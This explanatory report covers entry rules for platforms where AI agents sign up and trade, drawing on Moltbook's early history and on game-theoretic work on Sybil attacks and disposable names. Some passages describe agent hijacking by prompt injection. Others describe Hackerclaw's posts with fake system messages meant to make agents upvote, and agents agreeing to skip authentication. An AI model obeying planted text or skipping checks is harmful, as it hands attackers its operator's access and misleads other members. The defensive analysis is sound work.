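# Entry and membership rules for open platforms where autonomous agents interact

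## What an entry rule decides and whom it must keep out

An entry rule is a condition that a software agent, or whoever runs it, must meet to join an online platform or gain further rights there. Shops, forums and payment networks have long set such conditions for people, such as having an email address, a bank account or a licence. In early 2026 several platforms opened to software that signs up, posts and trades by itself, and their owners had to decide what to require of it. A lax rule lets in spammers and fraudsters, while a strict one may stop them but also burdens honest entrants and can shelter existing members from competition.

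An agent here is software that pursues a task over many steps and acts on a platform without a human approving each step. Most current agents consist of a large language model and a program that runs the model in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes this loop, in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for it. The platform owner runs the shared environment and sets or enforces its entry rules. A newcomer is an entrant with no record on the platform, whether honest or not. An incumbent is an established member with a record, customers or a say in the rules.

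Clawslist's *Terms of Service* (2026) describe a marketplace where agents post listings, negotiate deals and trade services while people watch and manage them. ClawHub is a registry of "skills", which are packages that add an ability to an agent. Agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, install skills from it, and some have turned out to contain malware. A registry's entry rule therefore applies mainly to what a publisher uploads. Moltbook is a social site modelled on Reddit, where agents write the posts and comments and vote on them.

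### The parts of an entry decision

A platform owner has to decide whether the entry rule admits models, instances, accounts, or operators. A model is a trained network that thousands of unrelated operators may be using at once. An instance, as Reid and colleagues use the term, is one running copy of a model, an agent with its own context that behaves as a distinct entity. An account is little more than a name in a database and a secret key, so anyone who holds the key can act as the agent. If the rule admits an operator, that operator may bring as many agents as the rule allows. The choice affects what a ban can do when something goes wrong. Banning a model shuts out every operator who uses it. If the platform owner bans an account instead, its operator can open another unless the owner knows who the operator is.

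Some terms of service treat the agent itself as a party. SpaceMolt's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern an online game designed mainly for agents, list "an AI agent" alongside individuals and legal entities as able to enter into the agreement. The practical effect is unclear, because a court has no obvious way to hold software to a contract.

An entry rule also decides what evidence an applicant must provide. The applicant might show control of an email address, solve a puzzle, send an identity document, deposit money, submit code for review or point to a record elsewhere. Each kind of evidence proves something narrow. For example, showing control of an account on X, formerly Twitter, doesn't establish how many other accounts the same person holds or whether the agent is safe to deal with.

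A platform can grant an admitted agent its rights all at once or in stages. Those rights determine the exposure, which is the most that other members can lose to the agent before someone stops it. Exposure is low if the agent is limited to three posts a day and high if it can spend customers' money.

Somebody must also be able to revoke the rights. The platform owner usually can, and an operator can cut off their own agent, but the evidence may lapse without either of them acting. Moltbook shows an operator's X handle on the agent's profile. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) looked up 1,494 of these handles and found that 213 belonged to accounts that had been suspended, renamed or deleted, so the public link from those agents to a responsible person no longer worked.

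### Why agents are unlike human applicants

An employer has to hire each worker separately, but an operator with one working agent can start a thousand more from the same specification and pay only for the computing. Reid and colleagues point out that a single flaw then recurs in every copy, which produces failures across the whole population at once. But the platform owner can also learn something about all the copies by testing one, as long as they stay identical.

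Copies of an agent often don't stay identical. Forking an agent means copying it and then editing the copy, which can be done in a minute. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that on Moltbook, a few text files written by the operator define what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up. Two forks can share a past and behave quite differently, so the good record of one is weak evidence about the other. An operator can also rewrite these files after the platform has admitted the account, and the account keeps its record.

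Agents also run without rest. *Autoreflection* (2026) follows one Moltbook account, eudaemon_0, that produced 310 posts and 6,224 comments over eleven days, an average of one comment every two and a half minutes. At that pace an agent can do a lot of damage before a human moderator looks at a complaint. A week's delay before full access will deter a human spammer far more than it will deter an operator with ten thousand idle accounts.

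Punishment works less well on agents than on people. Reid and colleagues note that agent identities are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to software. A penalty deters only if it reaches the operator, which requires knowing who the operator is.

### Five attackers

A mass Sybil attacker creates many identities to pose as many members. The attacker can have these identities vote for and review each other, or use them to make a fringe opinion look like a consensus. The attacker needs identities that take little money or effort to create, so any rule that requires payment or work for each one makes the attack harder.

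A whitewasher is an attacker that cheats, gets a bad record, then drops that identity and returns under a new one. It may need only one identity at a time. Where new identities are free, members have reason to distrust every newcomer, including honest ones.

The patient attacker behaves well until other members trust it enough to make an attack profitable. A seller might deliver a hundred small orders, then take the money for a large one and vanish. The good behaviour may even earn a profit while it lasts. No entry check can catch this attacker, because there is nothing to find at the time of entry.

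A rich attacker, perhaps a criminal group or a competitor, will pay any fee or deposit smaller than what it expects to gain from the attack. Raising the fee or deposit enough to stop such an attacker may shut out most honest newcomers first.

The hardest case for an entry rule is an outsider who hijacks an honest member's agent. The outsider may steal the account's key or use prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent reads and obeys as an instruction. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, explains that the attacker may then inherit the agent's existing permissions, such as access to its operator's inbox, calendar and files. The attacker also uses the platform access that the operator gained by meeting every entry condition. Stricter entry rules could make things worse if other members trust an admitted agent more because admission was difficult.

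### Attack cost, newcomer cost and the two errors

We can compare rules as different as a puzzle and a deposit by the burdens they place on attackers and on honest newcomers. The attacker's burden is the least an attacker must spend to get a given amount of access or influence despite the rule. The newcomer's burden is the money, time, disclosure and lost business the rule demands. A good rule makes the attacker's burden much larger than the newcomer's.

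Suppose a platform owner charges $5 for each account. An honest operator with one agent pays $5, and someone who wants 10,000 votes pays $50,000. The fee does little to deter other attackers. A whitewasher pays $5 per fraud and continues if each fraud brings in more than that. The fee is trivial to a patient or rich attacker, and a hijacker pays nothing because the victim has already paid. The cost of an attack depends on the attacker and their aim, so a single figure for how secure an entry rule is doesn't mean much.

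Every entry rule also admits some bad entrants and refuses some good ones. Suppose 1,000 agents apply, 40 of them belonging to attackers, and a check catches 90% of those 40 but wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. It stops 36 of the attackers' agents, admits four and turns away 48 honest agents. If an attacker can easily keep reapplying, with the same one-in-ten chance each time, it gets in after ten tries on average. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how difficult it is to try again. Which error is worse depends on how much harm a wrongly admitted agent can do, which is less on a forum than on a payment network.

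Wrongful refusals are easy to overlook because a refused agent usually leaves no trace on the platform. In one visible case, Moltbook's check for human impostors briefly suspended eudaemon_0, whose timing looks strongly automated, for failing a challenge meant to prove that it was an AI, and the site later reinstated it. *Autoreflection* notes that eudaemon_0 had described a safer way of building agents, and that the check would refuse an agent built that way because it could not answer a challenge delivered through the site's own content.

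### Moltbook in early 2026

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026 and has said that he left all of the coding to an AI assistant. A screenshot of the homepage, published by the software developer Simon Willison, shows the sign-up steps. The operator sent their agent a link to the instructions, the agent registered and returned a "claim link", and the operator then posted a tweet to verify ownership. Registration came before this human check and took a single automated request with no password or key, as *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes.

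Within days the site was advertising 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security firm Wiz, describes how its researchers found the site's database open to anyone. The database listed about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. The site didn't limit the rate of registration, so a simple loop could have created millions more agents. It also didn't check that an "agent" was software, so a person could post through the same interface and the post would appear as an agent's.

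The average of 88 is easy to misread, because most of the registered agents seem to have done nothing. 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts from the site's first seventeen days and found that they came from about 39,500 accounts. By March, Moltbook claimed 2.8 million agents, of which operators had verified just under 200,000 (about 7%) on X, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’*. The agent profiles that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected were linked to 106,916 X handles, and only eight of those handles had more than one agent.

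Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that there were no bot farms, which goes further than their evidence. The median handle had no followers, and 71% had neither a profile picture nor a description. These accounts could belong to new users with one account each or to fewer people with many throwaway accounts, and the X check could not distinguish the two. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found four accounts that had written 32% of all comments in his data, with gaps of about 12 seconds between them, which looks a lot like central control. The number of people behind the active agents remains unknown.

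Even one account could do a lot of harm. On 31 January, an account called Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in one minute. 10a Labs attributes 7,179 posts that day to Hackerclaw and a similarly named account, probably run by the same operator. Of those posts, 1,884 carried fake system messages meant to make other agents upvote and follow. A cap on posting would have prevented this, unlike a cap on registrations.

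The open database made hijacking just as cheap. It held the keys of every registered agent, so an outsider could take over any account with a single request, including the site's best-known ones. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled all the keys, which withdrew access from honest and dishonest members alike. Li measured how regularly each account posted, on the theory that unattended agents keep a schedule and human prompting disturbs it. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, against 36.9% overall. Unattended agents had to wait until their operators noticed the outage. (The outage itself may have made some regular posters look irregular, so the true difference could be smaller.)

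After that, the platform added rules piecemeal. From 8 February, a new agent could make up to three posts and 20 comments and join one new community in its first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that average first-day activity fell from 32.9 actions to 4.0. Posts per new agent fell only from 3.78 to 3.57, which is still above the limit of three, so some agents must have exceeded it.

Moltbook also added a puzzle, a garbled arithmetic problem written in words. Under the instructions reproduced in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent has five minutes to answer and is suspended after ten failures. A person can solve the puzzle by hand, and a script can pass it to a language model, as 10a Labs observed, so passing requires only access to one or the other. In the week after the puzzle appeared in the site's instruction file on 25 February,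 the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The same update loosened the rules on following other agents, so the puzzle may not have caused the rise, but it did not stop the spam. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which used data running to late March, still could not determine which agents were autonomous, because the site did not verify autonomy.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. In an internal post quoted in TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*, Meta vice-president Vishal Shah described the attraction as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". The registration rule seems to have changed less than that phrase suggests, since an X account remained the only way to sign up. DigitalToday, drawing on Business Insider, reported that new terms set a minimum age of 13 and make operators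 fully responsible for what their agents do, whereas the old terms made the AI responsible for posts. Members can therefore hold someone responsible for an agent's conduct, provided that the X account leads to a real person.

### Communities that refuse agents

Some communities avoid the problem by admitting no agents. In August 2026, Szell (2026) announced the rule "Only human users" for datasci.social, a server on the social network Mastodon, after AI bots had driven up attempted sign-ups by more than 1,000% within weeks. He expected the bots to ignore it. Such a ban makes joining only slightly harder for people but excludes honest agents completely. How hard it is for attackers to evade depends entirely on how well the server can tell a person from a program.

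## Why free identities make newcomers pay

Even a platform that welcomes agents needs to know whether two accounts belong to the same operator. Otherwise, it can't stop Sybil attackers or whitewashers. Computer scientists and economists studied this problem around 2000, with file-sharing networks and auction sites in mind. Their results explain why members of open platforms tend to treat newcomers badly and why that is hard to avoid.

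### Telling identities apart without an authority

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether a computer on a network can establish that two unknown identities belong to different participants when no trusted authority vouches for them. In his model, every message reaches every participant, and standard cryptography prevents anyone from stealing another's identity. Honest participants present one identity each, while an attacker presents as many as it can. Defense is easier under these conditions than on the real internet, so his negative results apply there too.

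The only direct evidence that two identities belong to different parties is that together they can do something one party could not. A platform might send each applicant a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve and almost none to check. In Douceur's example, the applicant must find numbers that, when combined with a random number from the platform and run through a scrambling function, give a result ending in a set number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected work. But the weakest honest applicant must be able to finish in time, so an attacker with a thousand times that applicant's computing power can pass as a thousand applicants.

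Even that limit holds only if the platform tests everybody at the same moment. An attacker who takes the tests one after another can use the same machine for each and create unlimited identities. Storage is a partial exception, because a platform can give an applicant a large file to keep and ask for random pieces of it later. But the test means little unless the file fills most of the applicant's disk, which leaves little room for useful work. Moltbook accounts answer their word problems separately rather than all at once, so one operator with one language model can answer for any number of accounts.

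Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem. If ten vouchers are enough, ten colluding attackers can admit as many fake members as they like, and so can a smaller group with enough computing power to obtain ten identities. Honest members can also vouch for fakes without knowing it. Unless all honest members test newcomers at the same time, a single attacker with one cheap machine can approach them ten at a time and present a different identity to each group, gaining 1,000 identities from 10,000 honest members.

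Douceur concludes that a system without an authority would need members with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests of everyone, and more members vouching for each newcomer than there are attackers. His proofs are hard to dispute, but his claim that no large system can meet these conditions is a judgement. Agents make that judgement seem safer, because one operator may run a single agent on a laptop while another rents thousands of machines for an hour.

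An agent platform usually has an owner who can delete accounts, but the owner can serve as the missing authority only if somebody ties accounts to real parties. Otherwise, the owner has no better idea than a stranger of who is behind them. Douceur notes that some systems depend implicitly on an outside authority. For instance, a network that recognises machines by their internet addresses relies on whoever assigns the addresses, and a change that party makes for unrelated reasons can undo the protection. Moltbook relied on X in much the same way, so its check on operators could be no better than X's control of duplicate accounts.

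### A game with disposable names

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) used a repeated game to work out how members should treat strangers when they can't tell a returning cheat from a real newcomer. In each period, a random draw pairs the M active players, and each pair plays once. A fraction α of the players then leaves for good and the same number of new players arrives, so a player stays for 1/α periods on average, or ten periods if α is 0.1.

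The two players in a pair might be traders who have agreed on a swap. Each can cooperate by sending the goods, or cheat by keeping them. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs:

| Your choice | The other player cooperates | The other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | You get 1, the other gets 1 | You get −1, the other gets 2 |
| Cheat | You get 2, the other gets −1 | You get 0, the other gets 0 |

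You earn one more point in that period by cheating, whatever the other player does. But each act of cheating lowers the pair's total by one point, from 2 if both cooperate to 1 if one cheats and 0 if both do. Friedman and Resnick measure efficiency by the average payoff per player per period, which is 1 if everyone always cooperates and 0 if everyone always cheats.

Every player can look up the full history of every name. Before each period, a player can drop their name and take a new one for free, and the others then see only a newcomer.

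If names were permanent, members could trust strangers. They would cooperate with everyone except a player who had broken this rule in the previous period, whom they would cheat in return. A player who cheated would gain 1 point immediately and lose 2 in the next period, if still around to be punished. With α at 0.1, the expected loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, which is more than the gain, so everyone would cooperate.

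This arrangement fails when new names are free. A cheat can take a new name, meet another trusting partner and cheat again, earning 2 points every period while an honest player earns 1. Every other player is tempted to do the same, so a community that trusts strangers unconditionally can't last.

Members could instead punish everyone. Under this rule, once anyone has cheated, all players cheat from then on. A cheater can't escape this by changing names, and if no one makes mistakes, the threat keeps everyone honest. Friedman and Resnick add a small probability ε that a player does the opposite of what they intended. One mistake then ends cooperation permanently, even if someone only pressed the wrong key or lost a connection and appeared to have walked out.

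A milder version of the rule restores cooperation after a few periods of punishment, but in a large community the next error happens almost immediately. If 10,000 players each err once in a thousand periods, they make ten errors per period on average, and only about one period in 22,000 has none. A malicious player could also trigger the punishment on purpose, and Friedman and Resnick find it hard to imagine that nobody would do so for fun.

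### Paying dues

Friedman and Resnick call the convention that survives mistakes "paying your dues". When a newcomer meets a veteran (anyone with a clean record of at least one period), the newcomer cooperates and the veteran may cheat. Two veterans cooperate with each other, as do two newcomers. If a player breaks these rules, every later partner cheats them under that name, so they drop it and start again as a newcomer. Because veterans may cheat newcomers, players have a reason to keep an established name.

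It has to be unpleasant enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. Consider a veteran who is tempted to cheat another veteran, in a very large population where mistakes are rare. The gain is 1 point. With probability 1 − α the cheat is still there in the next period, but as a newcomer. Most likely (again with probability 1 − α) the cheat then meets a veteran and gets −1 where a veteran would have got 1, a loss of 2. With probability α the cheat meets another newcomer and gets 1 where a veteran could have taken 2, a loss of 1. The expected loss is therefore

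(1 − α) × [2(1 − α) + α] = (1 − α)(2 − α).

With α at 0.1, this comes to 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 points, which is more than the gain of 1, so veterans don't need to cheat newcomers every time. In Friedman and Resnick's version, a public random signal picks the periods in which they do. A probability of 1/1.71, or about 58%, is just enough to remove the temptation.

The efficiency cost follows from counting how often this happens. A randomly chosen player is a veteran facing a newcomer with probability α(1 − α), and cheats with probability 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)]. Multiplying the two gives α/(2 − α), and since each act of cheating destroys one point, the average payoff is

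1 − α/(2 − α).

With α at 0.1 this is about 0.947, so the dues destroy 5.3% of what the players could have earned. Because a player pays dues only on arrival, the loss over a whole stay hardly changes with turnover, while the share lost depends heavily on how long the stay is:

| Fraction replaced each period (α) | Average stay in periods | Average payoff per period | Points lost over an average stay |
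|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.947 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.889 | 0.56 |

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other convention does noticeably better when α is below 0.3, the population is large and mistakes are rare. Under those conditions, no set of strategies that players would stick to can yield an average payoff meaningfully above 1 − α/(2 − α). They show that veterans must, on average, do enough better than newcomers that nobody gains by cheating and re-entering, and that the least wasteful way to create this gap is to transfer value from newcomers to veterans. Having newcomers start with small, low-value deals also creates a gap, but it wastes more because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

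Players do not share the 5.3% average loss equally. With α at 0.1, a newcomer expects to lose about 1.05 points to dues in the first period, so the expected payoff for that period is slightly negative. A player who stays for the average ten periods recovers about half of this by cheating later newcomers, but an honest newcomer who leaves after one period recovers nothing. Incumbents therefore gain at the expense of people who have done nothing wrong, even though nobody in the model is trying to keep out competitors.

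In practice, the dues newcomers face are usually milder than being cheated outright. On eBay around 2000, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship immediately to an established one, and new sellers might have to accept lower prices. When people arranged trades of Magic cards online, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first and hope the other would send one back. Moltbook's limits on an account's first day are also a kind of dues, though what newcomers lose does not go to established members.

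Limits like these deter an attacker only if each new identity costs something. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) makes this a design constraint for rate limits in general. If Moltbook's limit of three posts had been in force on 31 January, Hackerclaw's operator would have needed 1,667 new accounts to publish the same 4,999 posts, but could have registered them for free.

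### Entry fees and unreplaceable names

A platform can charge the dues openly, as an entry fee for each name. If the owner shares the money equally among existing members, the fee transfers value between members without destroying any. But members may then stay just to collect their share, and anyone who expects a short stay won't get their money back. If the owner keeps the fees or gives them to charity, those problems disappear, but the fee keeps out people who would gain less from joining than the fee costs.

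Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with players who differ in wealth. For a poor player, one unit of money matters as much as one point in the game, while for a wealthy player it matters a hundredth as much. With α at 0.1, a wealthy player who gains 1 point by cheating has a 90% chance of still being there to pay the fee again, so the fee must be at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 111 units, to make cheating unprofitable. A poor player can expect at most 10 points from an entire stay and will refuse to pay more than 10 units. No single fee is therefore low enough for poor players to accept and high enough to deter wealthy ones from cheating. A bond that entrants forfeit only for breaking the rules spares most honest members the expense, but Friedman and Resnick prefer fees in one respect, because a bond requires somebody to judge who broke the rules and a fee does not.

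Their other remedy is to let people commit to a single name. A trusted issuer gives each person at most one special identifier for a given "arena", which might be one auction site or a whole family of forums. Ordinary names remain free, but members treat anyone using one as a probable cheat, so everybody who intends to behave takes a special identifier. The average payoff returns to 1, apart from occasional mistakes. This works for rich and poor alike because the identifier needn't cost an honest person anything. Members can trust a stranger who has one because that person can't have dropped an earlier one with a bad record.

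The issuer must know who is applying in order to refuse a second request, but it doesn't have to know which name each person uses. Friedman and Resnick propose blind signatures, which they explain with an envelope lined with carbon paper. You write your new name on a sheet, seal it in the envelope and sign the outside. The issuer checks that you haven't applied before and signs the envelope too, and the carbon paper transfers its signature to the sheet. You can then show members a signed name that the issuer has never seen. (If you use it immediately, the issuer can still guess that it belongs to the latest applicant.)

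The scheme gives one organisation a lot of power. Competing issuers would have to share their lists of applicants to stop people from applying twice, so each arena ends up with a single issuer. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the position, with a fixed price per identifier and regular audits. A cheat can also borrow or buy other people's true identities and get an identifier with each. Making the arena wider means a bad record follows a cheat to more places, but it also links activities that an honest person may have good reasons to keep separate, such as membership of an Alcoholics Anonymous group.

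Permanent names are harder on anyone the platform judges wrongly. In the model, a player has one bad period after a mistake, and then the others cooperate again. If a platform instead banned offenders for life, an honest operator banned by mistake could never return. For agents, the issuer would also have to issue names per operator rather than per agent, because an operator can copy an agent at will.

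### What reputation scores can't do

In Friedman and Resnick's model, players see each other's whole record. Most platforms instead condense the record into a score based on what members report about each other, and an attacker with many identities can submit many reports. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) treat whitewashing, poor or dishonest feedback, and Sybil attacks as separate threats in a textbook chapter on reputation systems, and the dues model addresses only whitewashing.

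Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that symmetric scores can't withstand Sybil attacks. If members are drawn as dots, with arrows showing how much each trusts the others, a symmetric score depends only on the pattern of arrows and not on which member occupies which place in it, so no member gets special treatment. Under any symmetric score, some member can improve its ranking by creating fake identities (Loiseau 2016, *Network Economics*), even if it can add only one.

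An attacker that can add as many accounts as it likes can copy the entire network with fake members, keeping the same arrows between them. The fake version of the top-ranked member then has the same pattern of arrows around it as the real one, so a symmetric score must rate them equally. Even an attacker at the bottom of the ranking can therefore own an account rated as high as the best. A score that rates everyone the same avoids this, but it is useless. Copying a whole community would be a huge job for a person, but a script could easily have registered the roughly 39,500 accounts needed to match those that posted on Moltbook in the first seventeen days.

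Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that the result concerns global scores, which are the same for every viewer. Some scores avoid the problem by measuring trust outward from a chosen member, but then someone has to choose that member. Stannat and colleagues also argue that ranking is too narrow a test. A thousand fake accounts with mediocre scores may each persuade honest members to do a little work for them, and the attacker profits from the total. They propose comparing everything an attacker's identities receive with what the attacker actually contributed.

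A platform might instead accept some manipulation and cap the damage. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) does this for systems that predict what a user will like from other users' ratings. Its algorithm gives each new rater very little influence. After the user rates an item, the algorithm checks whether each earlier rating improved the prediction, and raises or lowers that rater's influence accordingly. To limit the total damage from n fake raters to c, the platform sets the starting influence so that no rater can do more than c/n of net harm. The guarantee covers the immediate effect of each rating, but not schemes that mislead the system now to exploit it later.

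Genuine newcomers lose influence because the algorithm largely ignores their first ratings too. The information it discards from each of them grows in proportion to log(n/c). Resnick and Sami prove that in the worst case every algorithm with the same protection must lose about as much, since it takes many ratings to tell an informed rater from a lucky guesser. With c at 1, preparing for a million fake raters instead of a thousand only roughly doubles the loss, but this assumes that the platform can put some limit on n. Against unlimited fake raters, a robust system would have to ignore genuine raters completely. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposes a protocol that limits the damage done by each malicious user, but the total can still grow with the number of identities, so the entry rule still has to make identities scarce.

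### How well the assumptions fit agents

Friedman and Resnick had in mind people on auction sites, game servers and support forums. Their argument applies most easily to agents if we treat the operator as the player, since the operator gains from cheating and can decide to change names. Dues, like any other penalty, deter cheating only if they affect the operator.

The assumption that histories are public and accurate is only partly true. A platform can log every message more completely than eBay could, and anyone could read Moltbook's posts. But the log of a sale may not show whether the work was good, and the platform then has to rely on what the buyer and seller report. Friedman and Resnick set this problem aside, but they mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave deserved negative feedback, apparently because users feared receiving it in return.

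Their players also hold one name at a time and don't choose their partners. Under random pairing, if an operator held 100 of 10,000 accounts, each would have only about a 1% chance of being paired with another of the operator's accounts in any given match. On a marketplace such as Clawslist, where agents negotiate their own deals, the operator can pair its accounts deliberately. An honest newcomer pays dues to strangers, but the operator's new account can pay them to its old one and build up a clean record, with the operator losing almost nothing overall.

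Friedman and Resnick assume that players don't know when they will leave, but an operator can plan when its agent will leave and have it cheat in the last period without consequences. Dues also take a smaller share of earnings from agents that stay longer. The account eudaemon_0 posted or commented 6,534 times in eleven days. If each of those had been one period of the game, dues would have taken less than 0.01% of its earnings, though this is only a rough indication because comments aren't trades. An agent started for a single job has no later periods in which to make up for the dues. If more than about 38% of players leave each period, (1 − α)(2 − α) falls below 1 and dues no longer deter cheating, because a cheat comes out ahead even if veterans cheat newcomers every time.

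The model assumes that a cheat always gains 1 point, which is probably the assumption that fits worst. An agent on a payment network may handle a $5 order one day and a $5,000 order the next. With α at 0.1, a returning cheat loses at most 1.71 points to one period of dues, so any opportunity worth more than that is profitable, and an attacker can wait for one.

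## Tying each agent to an accountable person, company or device

An identity check works against Sybil attackers and whitewashers, who need several identities on a platform, by making the second identity harder to get than the first. An honest operator needs only one. Someone who already has a phone pays nothing extra to register with its number, but has to buy or rent another number to register again. Under Friedman and Resnick's ideal of one name per person, nobody could get a second identity. Real checks are weaker than that, and how much weaker depends mainly on what they tie the agent to.

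### The steps of a check

The operator first enrols with an issuer, which might be the platform owner, a government office or a specialised registry. The issuer asks for proof, such as a texted code, a passport or a signature from a security chip, and searches its records for an earlier enrolment with the same evidence. If it finds none, it issues a credential, a signed statement that names a cryptographic key. Only someone who controls the secret half of the key can use the credential.

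The agent then presents the credential to the platform and uses the secret key to sign a random number the platform has just chosen. A thief who copies the credential without the key can't produce that signature. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a worldwide registry in which platforms repeat this check at every request and credentials last about five minutes.

The last step is revocation, where an operator may want to withdraw an agent's authority without erasing the record of who was responsible for it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership from delegation. In its example, Alice is an agent's accountable owner, and she gives it a separate credential to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. When that credential expires, the ownership record still shows who answers for the earlier trades.

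The platform's ordinary software should enforce these steps, because agents may skip them. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which language-model agents had credentials for authenticating each other but occasionally agreed to skip the authentication.

### Phone numbers and social accounts

Of the common forms of identity evidence, a phone number is the cheapest to fake. Vendors use racks of SIM cards to receive platforms' verification texts, then sell the codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University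 of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

Phone verification for an X account costs about $0.10 on average. An attacker could therefore get 1,000 new X accounts past the phone check for around $100 and use them to claim 1,000 agents on Moltbook. Some attempts fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time and those from another over 90%. Even if every X account took five paid attempts, the total cost would be only about $500.

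WhatsApp and Telegram cost more, at $1.02 and $0.89. The researchers point out that these apps show users' phone numbers to others, so an attacker who wants to pass as a local has to rent a local number. A platform owner might also make attacks more expensive by showing members which country an account comes from, although many of the vendors also sell ways around such labels.

An attacker can also skip the check by buying an account that has already passed it. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler offering TikTok accounts that have passed China's real-name registration. Another site advertises Google Ads accounts with elevated trust for between £5 and €300. These are only advertised prices, and a buyer may not get a working account, but the listings suggest that a document check protects a platform poorly if members can easily sell their accounts.

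### Domain names

Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a draft specification that ties each agent to a domain its operator controls, which businesses that run agents usually have already. An agent's name, such as v1.0.0.payments.example.com, combines a version number with that domain. The service also keeps a transparency log, a public record designed to make later tampering visible. Another agent can then check that the name belongs to the domain, that the registration is current and that the other party holds the matching key.

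An attacker doesn't need to forge any of this, because anyone can register another domain, often for a few dollars a year. The holder of a domain can also create any number of names under it, so a platform owner who wants to count operators has to treat all names under example.com as one operator. That would be unfair to unrelated customers of a hosting service who share its domain.

It is also hard to tell from a domain who is behind it. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, leaves checks on registrants to the registry for each domain ending, an approach its founding chair, Esther Dyson, calls "pretty laissez-faire". Drake objects that domains expire and pass to new holders. If members attach an agent's good record to its domain, a cheat could wait for the domain to lapse, then buy it and inherit the record.

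### Companies and unique people

A platform can require a registered company behind each agent, which gives an injured member someone to sue. But the company might hold few assets, and an operator can usually form another. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) discuss proposals in Argentina and Delaware for a new kind of company that agents would run, and warn that people could use such companies to escape liability.

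A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person who hasn't enrolled before. The issuer might compare passports or biometric scans to catch repeat applications. The holder can then show a platform, without giving a name, that they are a person with no other account there. Attackers can't create extra people as easily as extra companies, but they can still pay people to enrol and hand over their credentials. The price would depend on what those people expect to lose. Someone who never plans to use the platform might sell a credential cheaply, but would ask for more if banks and employers relied on the same one.

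These schemes aim at one account per person, which doesn't carry over directly to agents. *Toward Web 4.0* suggests defining an agent's uniqueness by its model, operator and declared capabilities. An operator can change the declared capabilities in a minute, so it seems more practical to count people and let each of them vouch for several agents. A person could vouch by signing an ownership credential for each agent they run. The platform would still use personhood credentials to count each person once, and it would have to decide how many agents each person may bring.

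### Security chips

Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that holds cryptographic keys and does not release their secret halves. Its manufacturer gives it a built-in key and a certificate for that key. Drake's proposal uses this to make identities scarce:

1. A registrar, which is a company accredited to enrol agents, checks that a recognised manufacturer signed the certificate.
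2. The registrar encrypts a random secret that only this chip can decrypt, and asks the chip to create a signing key. The chip uses the secret to authenticate its reply, which shows that the signing key is inside the same chip.
3. The registrar computes a fingerprint of the built-in key. A central registry rejects it if it already backs another identity.
4. The registry gives the agent a permanent identifier of 20 random consonants.

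A chip often has several certified keys. If registrars accepted any of them, an operator could get one identity per key, so Drake requires every registrar to use the same type of key. The procedure for a USB security token is similar but takes the fingerprint from the token's serial number.

Agents without such hardware can enrol at lower tiers:

| Tier | Where the agent's key is | What a second identity takes |
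|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A physical TPM | Another physical TPM |
| Portable | A smart card or USB token | Another card or token |
| Enclave | A protected area of a device's processor | Another key, possibly on the same device |
| Virtual | A cloud provider's or virtual machine's protected storage | Another key from whoever runs the infrastructure |
| Declared | Ordinary software | Another key, which costs almost nothing |

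The registry never releases a fingerprint, even after an agent shuts down. A whitewasher therefore needs new hardware to return at the top two tiers, but can return at the declared tier for free. Whether the scheme deters anyone depends on what each platform grants each tier. In an earlier version from April 2026, Drake suggested that a financial service might accept only the top two, while a public chat service could accept all five with different rate limits.

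At the top tiers, an attacker can use ordinary devices without forging anything. A rich attacker can buy them in bulk, and a criminal who already controls thousands of infected computers might be able to enrol their unused chips.

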